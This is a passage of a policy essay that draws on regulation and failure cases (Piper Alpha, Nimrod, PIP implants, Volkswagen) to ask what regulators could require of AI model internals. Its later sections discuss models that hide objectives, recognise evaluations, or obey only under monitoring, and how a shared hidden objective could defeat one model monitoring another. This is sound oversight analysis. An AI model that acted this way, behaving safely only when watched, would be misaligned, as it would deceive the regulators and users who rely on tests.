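Extra steel cannot always replace inspection. Hexagon's *Nominal Thickness for this P Number* explains that the code requires X-rays of the whole weld above a certain thickness, which varies with the type of steel. The code also requires this for vessels that hold lethal substances. A thicker wall protects well against too much pressure, but it does much less to stop a crack from spreading through brittle metal.

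A finished vessel normally also has to pass a test from the outside, in which the maker fills it with water and raises the pressure to at least 1.3 times the permitted maximum. This test catches gross errors, but a vessel with a small crack can pass, and the crack can then grow over thousands of later loadings.

According to Lower and colleagues, the code's ordinary rules, in Division 1, do not consider fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause. A buyer who expects the pressure to rise and fall often has to say whether the design needs a fatigue analysis. The alternative rules in Division 2 require a fatigue screening and a much more detailed stress calculation for every design. In return, here too, a maker who knows more may build with less margin. For the most closely analysed vessels, the maker may divide the breaking stress by 2.4 instead of 3.5. This raises the allowable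 stress for SA-516 Grade 70 from 138 to 173 MPa, so the wall can be about a fifth thinner.

The science behind all this is unusually good. Engineers can calculate the stress in a wall, measure the strength of a steel and explain why a crack weakens it. But Lower and colleagues write that the code's simpler design rules evolved from "theory, experiment, and past successful experience", and the efficiencies of 0.85 and 0.70 look more like a committee's judgment than the result of a calculation. The code also leaves some hazards to the people who know how the vessel will be used. For example, it sets no compulsory figure for the extra metal a wall needs to withstand corrosion, because that depends on what the buyer puts inside.

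### Aircraft software

Software fails because its code is wrong for some combination of inputs, not because it corrodes or cracks. It usually fails the same way whenever that combination recurs.

Airliner software normally has to meet DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Engineers first do a risk assessment of what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and the result determines the software's level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, levels B, C and D cover progressively milder consequences, and level E is for software that has no effect on safety. The developer then has to meet the objectives listed for that level, of which there are 71 for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E.

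Many of the objectives concern the inside of the program. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the tracing rule for level A. Every system requirement must trace through more detailed software requirements to code and tests, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Certifiers object to code that nobody can trace to a requirement, even if it works correctly.

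Developers must also show that their tests exercise the structure of the code. They write the tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the program they reached. A gap may mean a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

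Suppose that a program raises the spoilers, the panels that destroy a wing's lift after landing, when "A and (B or C)" is true. A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that the aircraft's weight is on its wheels, and C that the wheels are turning. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Do the spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
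| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions can be tested with as few as 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

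If a programmer typed "and" in place of "or", the spoilers would stay down in test 1, so the rule would catch the mistake. Level B coverage could miss it, because a developer could achieve that coverage with two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, and the faulty program would pass both.

A tool can measure MC/DC almost exactly, and the requirement is full coverage, with an explanation for any code that the tests cannot reach. The link between coverage and harm is much looser than it is for welds, and nobody has a formula that converts coverage into crashes per flight hour. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software at any level, and it warns engineers not to use the levels as they would the failure rate of a pump or valve.

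Tracing and coverage also cannot show that the requirements were right. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that was working as its requirements specified pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Measuring how often the software fails would be simpler. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target for the aircraft as a whole, which is a less than one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Showing that software meets this target would be difficult because of the amount of testing required.

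If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers must run the program without a failure for long enough that a program with a rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of running that long without one. This requires e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT is about 3. If λ is one in a billion per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need about 340 years, and a single failure during that time would raise the total testing required to about 4.7 billion hours.

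Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the general case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to watch the failure rate fall as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, but this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, they would very rarely all fail together. But showing that they do fail independently would take an impractical amount of evidence, and people who solve the same hard problem tend to make some of the same mistakes.

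The one-in-a-billion target is ten thousand times more demanding than the 100,000 hours between failures that Penny and colleagues treat as the practical limit of testing. Regulators therefore rely on evidence about what is in the software and how engineers built it, which gives them good grounds for confidence but not a numerical failure rate. Navaie advises against copying the one-in-a-billion figure for AI, where nobody has the base rates or well-defined failure modes that such a figure needs.

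### Medicines

Drug regulators want to know what is in a tablet as well as what it does to patients. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules, defines a specification as a list of tests, the method for each, and the acceptance criteria. A requirement on an AI model's internal properties would take almost exactly the same form.

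A laboratory first checks the drug's identity, for example by shining infrared light through a sample and comparing the absorption pattern with that of a reference sample. The ICH guideline calls for a test that can distinguish the drug from closely related substances, so measuring how long the substance takes to pass through a single separation column is not enough.

For purity, the laboratory separates the sample into its components and measures each one. If patients take up to 2 g of a new drug a day, the maker must identify any impurity above 0.10% of the drug, or above 1 mg a day if that is less. Above 0.15%, or again 1 mg a day if that is less, the maker must also have evidence that the impurity is safe at that level. For a drug that patients take at 500 mg a day, 0.15% is 0.75 mg. (Makers must separately validate each test, by showing that it measures what it is supposed to measure.)

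Toxicologists derive the limits for particular substances from animal studies. For solvents left over from manufacturing, ICH uses this formula:

permitted daily exposure = (highest dose with no observed effect × body weight) / (F1 × F2 × F3 × F4 × F5)

The factors F1 to F5 allow for differences between species, differences between people, short studies, severe kinds of harm, and studies that found no harmless dose. ICH's worked example is acetonitrile, a solvent that the body partly converts to cyanide. Mice showed no effect at 50.7 mg per kilogram of body weight a day over 13 weeks. The formula assumes a person weighs 50 kg and sets F1 to 12 for going from mice to people, F2 to 10 for differences between people, F3 to 5 for the short study, and F4 and F5 to 1. This gives 50.7 × 50 / 600, or about 4.2 mg a day. ICH's table uses 4.1 mg, which is 410 parts per million of a product that patients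 take at 10 g a day.

The factor of 5 works much like the joint efficiency of a weld, in that less testing leads to a stricter requirement. A study that lasted at least half of a mouse's life would have had a factor of 1, and the same harmless dose would then have given a limit of about 21 mg.

ICH uses a separate method for chemicals that damage DNA, because even a very small dose may carry some risk of cancer. Toxicologists start from the daily dose that gives tumours to half of the test animals and assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. The accepted risk is one extra cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime, which is 50,000 times smaller than one half, so they divide the dose by 50,000. For NDMA, a potent carcinogen in rats, the starting dose is 0.0959 mg per kilogram of body weight. The limit for a 50 kg person is therefore 96 billionths of a gram a day.

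Nobody could check this limit directly, because an experiment that could detect one extra cancer in 100,000 would need an enormous number of animals. Aircraft software poses the same difficulty. Toxicologists instead use a theory of how chemicals cause cancer to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. They assume that risk falls in a straight line as the dose falls, which most of them regard as cautious.

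NDMA also shows that a purity test can miss a dangerous impurity. In 2018, regulators recalled many batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan after laboratories found NDMA in them. A manufacturer had changed its process some years earlier, and the new process produced the carcinogen as a by-product. At the highest daily dose of valsartan, 320 mg, the NDMA limit is 0.3 parts per million. The general threshold for identifying an impurity, 0.10%, is more than 3,000 times higher. Routine tests did not check for NDMA, and laboratories needed a far more sensitive method to measure it.

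Tests of identity and purity provide little evidence that a drug is safe. Thalidomide, which doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and would have done so even if every tablet had been perfectly pure. Clinical trials provide the evidence about a drug's effects, and the specification ensures that the tablets in the pharmacy match the ones in the trial. An AI developer can easily compare two files to confirm that the model on sale is the one evaluators tested, but finding out what that model will do is hard.

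### Does regulation by testing need a causal theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that cars and drugs are poor models for AI regulation. They think regulation by testing works only if a causal theory connects the test with later performance. Their main example is the crash test. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because slower crashes involve smaller forces. One staged crash is therefore evidence about many crashes that are never staged. Similarly, researchers can use a theory of how body weight affects a drug to decide which patients to include in a trial and which later patients the results will fit.

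They think deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, has no such theory. Training lets a model use any pattern in the data that helps it, and nobody knows in advance which patterns it will pick up. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If all the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word. It might then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

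Mathematical proof does not currently solve their problem. Even proving that a language model will always start a sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is in a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. They conclude that regulators should look only at how people use a model, not at its internals. A human would have to oversee every high-risk use, however well the model had scored, and low-risk products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes.

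The precedents support a weaker claim than this. Pressure vessels fit the theory well, but medicines fit it only partly, since companies sold aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Trial results can apply to later patients mainly because those patients resemble the ones in the trial. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulators often work with incomplete theories, and that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. If so, a regulator could also use a random sample of real conversations to estimate how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, without any theory of how the chatbot works. They answer that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, which makes the scores misleading even when the tests are hidden. Using new questions for each test would greatly reduce this problem. Their conclusion that no benchmark, however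 large, can indicate future behaviour therefore seems too strong for common failures under familiar conditions.

It is much more convincing for rare failures, new conditions and deliberate attacks. A developer can ask a model 3 billion questions far more easily than an airline can fly 3 billion hours. But the calculation works only if the test questions resemble those users will ask and the model behaves the same way on both, which a model with a hidden objective might not do.

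Even a sound causal theory justifies only certain generalisations. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, began crashing cars so that only the outer quarter of the front hit the barrier. The first eleven cars it tested were from luxury or near-luxury brands, and only three earned one of the top two ratings. Cars that did well in the older tests could do badly in this one, because much of the impact missed the structures that absorb a wider crash. The theory predicts the effect of a lower speed better than the effect of a different angle or point of impact.

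Aircraft software is an awkward case for Stanovsky and colleagues, because regulators rely on MC/DC without a theory that connects it to accident rates. But engineers can read the program. They can follow the spoiler decision line by line and work out what the computer will do with untested inputs. This gives them causal knowledge, though not a failure rate, and people mostly lack such knowledge of a trained model.

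### What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

Aviation regulators already face this problem, because manufacturers want to use machine learning to help pilots and air traffic controllers. DO-178C does not transfer well to trained networks. Weights determine a network's behavior as written code does in ordinary software, but no engineer wrote a requirement for any particular weight, so a weight cannot be traced to one. Zietsman, who uses the comparison to promote his own scheme for documents that govern AI, also cites randomness in the outputs. That seems a lesser difficulty, since engineers can set up a network with fixed weights to give the same output every time. MC/DC would be easy to achieve but nearly worthless, because the program that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions. A handful of tests could cover all of it and reveal almost nothing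 about what the network has learned.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has chosen an approach that it calls risk-based. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes what it expects from developers:

- They define what the system is for and the conditions under which it may operate.
- They show that the training data are accurate and representative of those conditions.
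- They test how well the model performs on new data, and how it copes with disturbances.
- They monitor it in service for declining performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour.

The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes four levels, from software that only gathers and analyses information to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. A software tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. EASA also wants users and authorities to have explanations that suit the situation, but it sets no limit on any internal property of a network.

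These rules are still in draft. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025 and presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing a technical standard, ED-324, and Zietsman gives its target date as December 2026. He describes a change of method in which developers would show that they had fully described the operating conditions, trace a model back to its data instead of tracing code to requirements, and set statistical bounds on the model's performance.

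This is more like a clinical trial than an X-ray of a weld. The developer defines a population, tests a representative sample and monitors for problems afterwards. This approach could work well for a camera that recognises runways, because engineers can list the kinds of runway, weather and light it will be used in. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list. The method also has the limits of testing, so it could not by itself support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

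### Would a measured internal property supply the missing theory?

Suppose an inspector could establish that a talking toy refuses a request when it internally represents the request as dangerous, and that the word "help" plays no role. The inspector would then have some reason to expect the toy to refuse when a child asks for the same thing in different words. This prediction would rest on a mechanism, as predictions about a car do, so it could extend to requests that nobody had tested.

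Regulators could use the measurement only if they also knew how the measured property affects behaviour. An X-ray of a weld is useful because engineers already know how cracks behave under load. To learn the equivalent for AI, researchers would need something like toxicology. They could build reference models that have a property in different strengths and see how each one behaves in many situations. They could then suppress the property and check whether the behaviour disappears. This would be easier than toxicology in one respect, because researchers can change a single activation and rerun exactly the same input, whereas toxicologists cannot return a patient to exactly the same state for a second test.

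Researchers would also have to find out how long a result stays valid. Further training can change a model's internals, so a regulator would probably need a new measurement after each round, just as a maker has to X-ray a weld again after repairing it. Even without more training, a model could behave differently once a customer gives it new instructions or connects it to new tools, so researchers would have to check whether the property still predicts behaviour in those settings.

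Where to put the limit depends on the property. A ban on hidden objectives could work like the ban on cracks, with no permitted amount. The regulator would not need to know how much harm each degree of the fault causes, but would need an instrument that finds the fault reliably. Before the valsartan recall, NDMA went undetected because nobody had used a method that could find it. A gap between what a model represents as true and what it says is more like an impurity, because some amount of it may be harmless in a given use. To set a limit, a regulator would need evidence of how much is harmful, and nobody has yet done the equivalent of the mouse studies.

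A regulator might also borrow the idea behind joint efficiency and place tighter restrictions on models whose internals nobody has inspected. Such a model might need a person's approval before it could send money or change files. For a steel vessel, the formula gives how much extra metal makes up for a missing X-ray. No comparable formula exists for how much human approval would make up for not knowing a model's objectives, so at first the regulator would have to guess. For the most capable models, a regulator might decide that no restriction is an adequate substitute for inspection, as ASME decided that extra metal is not an adequate substitute for X-raying thick welds.

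DO-178C's tracing rule excludes code that no requirement calls for, and nobody has to estimate how much damage the code would do. A hidden objective in a model is the same kind of fault, because nobody asked for it. But engineers can check what every line of an aircraft program is for, while nobody can yet list all the mechanisms in a large model. An inspector with a good instrument might be able to certify that a model lacks a particular objective, much as a laboratory certifies that a tablet contains no more than a set amount of NDMA, but neither could certify that nothing else unwanted is there.

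## How have such regimes failed in other industries?

An oil platform, a military aircraft, a brand of breast implant and a line of diesel cars all had official approval when they turned out to be dangerous or illegal. Inspectors had visited the platform, an independent adviser had signed off the aircraft's safety case, a certification company had audited the implant maker, and the cars had passed their emissions tests. The approvals failed for different reasons, and a rule about the internals of AI models could fail for any of those reasons.

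### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. It exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people.

At the time, inspectors enforced the same rigid regulations on every British offshore installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). The Department of Energy inspected Piper Alpha regularly. The minister responsible told Parliament that these visits had found a number of deficiencies and that Occidental had been successfully prosecuted for some of them (Hansard, 1990).

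Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* describes how the disaster began. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a light fuel that separates from natural gas. When one failed, the night crew switched on the other. They did not know that somebody had removed that pump's pressure safety valve and covered the opening with a metal plate tightened by hand. The paperwork was on a manager's desk, where nobody had seen it. The plate gave way under the pressure, and the escaping fuel exploded.

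The first explosion wrecked the platform's defences against fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, said in remarks reported by Energy Voice that Occidental had relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water-spray system, and lost both at once. It had rejected structural fireproofing and seabed isolation valves as impractical. Burning oil then spread to the deck below and after 20 minutes burned through a pipe carrying gas from a neighbouring platform, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. Smoke kept people from reaching the lifeboats. Most of the 62 people who escaped climbed down knotted ropes or jumped. Most of the dead were in the living quarters.

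An inspector who examined the valves, the water system and the lifeboats one at a time could have found each in working order and still learned little about what a single explosion would do to all of them. Suppose the shutdown valves and the water system each fail in one in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one in 10,000 emergencies. But if the explosion that causes the emergency also destroys both systems, they will fail together nearly every time.

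The rules were only part of the problem. Cullen also found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Piper Alpha already had a permit system meant to stop one crew from using equipment that another had taken apart. Writing in The Chemical Engineer, Cullen recalls that staff operated it "routinely in a casual and unsafe manner", and that an earlier accident had exposed the same weakness. In that accident, the night shift had improvised during a lifting job without getting another permit, and the day shift had not told them enough. A company inquiry into the accident did not examine the quality of the handover between shifts. A thorough inspector could have caught these weaknesses under the existing rules.

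Cullen's report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The operator of each installation had to write a safety case showing that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation whose safety case HSE had not accepted.

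Barrell (1992), who headed HSE's new offshore division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the safety case was designed to avoid examining particular pieces of hardware or activities in isolation. Operators had to consider how all the activities on an installation affected one another and keep the safety case up to date. But Barrell rejected the idea that everything should be negotiable, and Cullen himself had wanted tough minimum standards. The reform therefore combined risk management with some fixed requirements.

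The regime also needed a much bigger regulator. Barrell reports that the regulator's budget was due to rise from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. The division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, and it wanted about 400.

HSE reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk" in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), and put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. The evidence on risk is weaker than it sounds, because HSE was assessing its own regime and took the figures from a limited number of the operators' safety cases. Outside researchers surveyed 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. Managers generally supported the safety case but widely complained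 about paperwork. One company had to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design.

### Nimrod

The Nimrod was a British military reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for two years and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and met a very hot air pipe at the bottom of the fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no system for putting it out. He traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

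The Nimrod had a safety case, which cost £400,000 according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, prepared most of it between 2001 and 2005. A team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard as number H73. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, which nobody had assessed properly. The company gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable".

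Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence, partly because the permanent mid-air refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and crews had begun to fly the aircraft much harder in the late 1990s. In November 2004 a hot air pipe burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

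In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" and found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave small hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the aircraft's safety case, and very few there knew it existed. Auditors tended to check how a safety case had been produced rather than whether it was right. Authors set out to argue that the equipment was safe, when they should have been looking for reasons it might not be.

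These problems also arose outside the armed forces. Cullen, whose report had brought safety cases to the North Sea, led another inquiry after a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. According to Haddon-Cave, a former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, give a major role to the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and keep them short and easy to understand. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind writers that their job was to manage risk, not assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected the new name. The ministry did accept the need for an independent regulator,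 and the Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010.

Haddon-Cave's claim that a competent safety case would have saved XV230 is counterfactual, but it is plausible because the hazard was already on the list. A fixed rule might also have worked, such as a ban on exposed pipes hot enough to ignite fuel in any compartment where fuel could collect, unless the compartment had a fire suppression system. An inspector could have checked compliance in an afternoon, and nobody could have met the rule by calling the risk tolerable. But somebody would have had to think of the rule, and it would have covered only that danger.

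### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants in dozens of countries. In the EU at the time, makers of high-risk medical devices had to hire a notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to carry out conformity assessments. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

TÜV Rheinland examined a file describing the implants' design and audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making them consistently. The file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but from 2001 onwards PIP filled most of its implants with its own cheaper gel, made from industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in implants.

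TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010 when they followed up surgeons' reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

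About 300,000 women had received PIP implants, though estimates vary. A British expert group led by NHS medical director Bruce Keogh reported in 2012 that the implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands. The group did not find that the gel posed a significant long-term health risk, but many women had their implants removed or replaced.

Random sampling would probably have exposed PIP quickly. If three quarters of the implants contained the wrong gel and a laboratory could reliably tell the two gels apart, the chance that three randomly chosen implants would all pass would be 0.25³, or about 1.6%. PIP's invoices alone might have exposed it, since the company bought far too little of the right gel to fill the tens of thousands of implants it made each year.

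Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. However, if it had evidence that a device might not meet the legal requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to each country's law.

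Under that ruling, a certifier has a duty to look harder only when there is evidence that something is wrong, and a certifier that examines neither the products nor the accounts is unlikely to find any. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The EU changed the rules anyway. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes them compulsory at least once every five years. At these audits, the notified body must test samples of the devices or from the production process to check that they match the approved documents. For the riskiest class of device, which includes breast implants, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the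 quantities made or bought match the number of finished devices.

### Volkswagen

PIP deceived people who were not examining its product. Regulators did measure the exhaust from Volkswagen's diesel cars, but software in the cars detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran.

A car's official emissions test takes place on rollers in a laboratory, with the driver following a published pattern of speeds. Regulators have long known that an engine tuned for this test could pollute more on the road, so American and European law prohibits defeat devices as well as limiting emissions. European law defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to adjust or switch off part of the emission controls, and so makes them less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use. It allows exceptions, for example to protect the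 engine from damage or accident. The American definition is similar.

The ban on certain mechanisms in cars is a requirement on a product's internals, and it already applies to software. A car that contains a prohibited mechanism is illegal even if it passes every laboratory test. The ban defines these mechanisms by what they do, so a manufacturer cannot escape it by coding them differently.

American law also required manufacturers to disclose every mechanism that adjusts the emission controls and, for any that made the controls less effective, to explain why it was not a defeat device. Volkswagen left the cheating software out of its applications. Regulators did not routinely read the engine's code, so the disclosure rule depended on the manufacturer's honesty. The rule still gave regulators a second ground for acting against Volkswagen, because concealing the software was itself an offence.

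According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effectiveness on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

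Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting three diesel cars with portable analysers and driving them on ordinary roads in California and beyond. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the tests. The researchers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so diesel engines as such were not the explanation.

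The road tests showed that the cars polluted too much, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next models without an explanation. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from the first 482,000 American cars identified had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States, with a wide margin of error.

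Outside researchers later found the mechanism in the software from the engine computers. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) reports that the code compared the distance a car had covered over time with the patterns of known tests. This evidence would have been hard to explain away, but finding it took expert analysis of code that manufacturers do not publish.

In September 2015 the EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions to look for defeat devices. The EU had been preparing road tests before the scandal and made them binding for new models in September 2017. At first a diesel car could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the road test, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. From January 2020 the multiple for new models fell to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams. European manufacturers must now also describe their emission-control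 strategies to the authorities, and the Commission can arrange its own tests of cars.

The exceptions to the ban on defeat devices produced years of litigation. After the recall, some Volkswagen cars cleaned their exhaust fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C, which the company said protected the engine. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that this was also a defeat device, since temperatures in much of Europe are often lower. It ruled that the exception for protecting the engine covers only immediate risks of damage or accident that create a specific hazard while someone is driving, and cannot justify a device that would operate for most of the year.

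### What the cases imply for a rule about model internals

After Piper Alpha, British regulators had to consider how hazards combine. An AI regulator would have to do the same, so an inspector should measure the internal property with the model connected to the tools, files and other models that customers use with it. The inspector should also check whether one flaw could disable several safeguards. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a hidden objective that arose in training would probably be in both, so both could fail for the same reason.

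Nimrod and PIP are both reasons to examine the model itself as well as the developer's paperwork. If a rule only required developers to have a procedure for inspecting internals, they could easily satisfy it with documents. It would be better for the inspector to choose when to measure, and to measure the weights that customers are using. The inspector should also see the raw results, and an unresolved serious finding, like H73, should prevent the model's release. Somebody other than the developer has to read the evidence and have the authority to refuse approval. Formal independence does not ensure this, since QinetiQ was formally independent and signed anyway.

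Volkswagen's software shows why a regulator should test products under conditions where they cannot detect the test. This already matters for AI because some models can recognise evaluations. Inspectors could record activations during a random sample of ordinary use and compare them with activations from the official test. Reading activations need not change the model's input, which is an advantage over fitting an analyser to a car. The model may still recognise a test from its questions, and a developer could make the measurement less reliable by training the model to pass it.

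The ban on defeat devices is also the closest existing precedent for a ban on hidden objectives. A regulator could similarly define the fault by its function, for example as any learned mechanism that detects an evaluation and makes the model behave more safely during it than in normal use. Disclosure would work less well than it could have for Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote the cheating software and could have told the EPA about it, because an AI developer may not know that training has produced such a mechanism. The rule would have to require the developer to search for one by a stated method, and inspectors would need to repeat the search.

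## What could a regulator require of a model's internals?

This section assumes that inspectors can measure any property of a model's internals reliably and at reasonable cost. Nobody can do this yet, but the assumption lets us consider what would be worth requiring separately from whether the instruments are good enough. Even with perfect instruments, a regulator would have to decide what to look for and define it precisely enough for two inspectors to reach the same verdict.

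### Requiring developers to understand their systems

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set by the regulator. Its illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 each for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper gives no time period, so a developer could not tell whether a threshold covers a year or a model's whole life. This is still risk-based assurance, but the regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, which today is mostly up to the company.

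A developer could support its case with evidence about the model's outputs, internals and training. On internals, Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could require empirical evidence that developers understand how their systems operate. In a simulatability test, for example, developers must predict what a system will do in new situations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding similarly, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

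Wasil and colleagues also propose a test for deception. The developer gets two models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. One follows the developer's instructions, while the other follows them under monitoring but disregards them when it infers that the evaluator is inattentive. The developer must tell the models apart using only those inputs, so comparing outputs doesn't help. Guessing would be right half the time. In a harder version, the developer faces 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and the testers repeat the exercise in several settings.

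*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a condition that would make such a test possible. On at least some inputs, in effect,

P(s | h, safe) ≠ P(s | h, deceptive)

where h is what the model has seen and done so far and s is its internal state. The two models must tend to be in different internal states even when they act alike. If their internal states were equally likely on every input, reading them would add nothing.

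Passing the deception test would show that the developer's instruments work, but it would not clear any particular model for release. The developer would still have to use those instruments to examine the model it wants to release. The simulatability test is closer to a test of the model itself, but it is hard to turn into a threshold, since a developer could predict nearly all of a model's answers and still miss one trigger phrase. How much understanding is enough depends on which property the regulator is worried about, so a workable requirement has to name that property.

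### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

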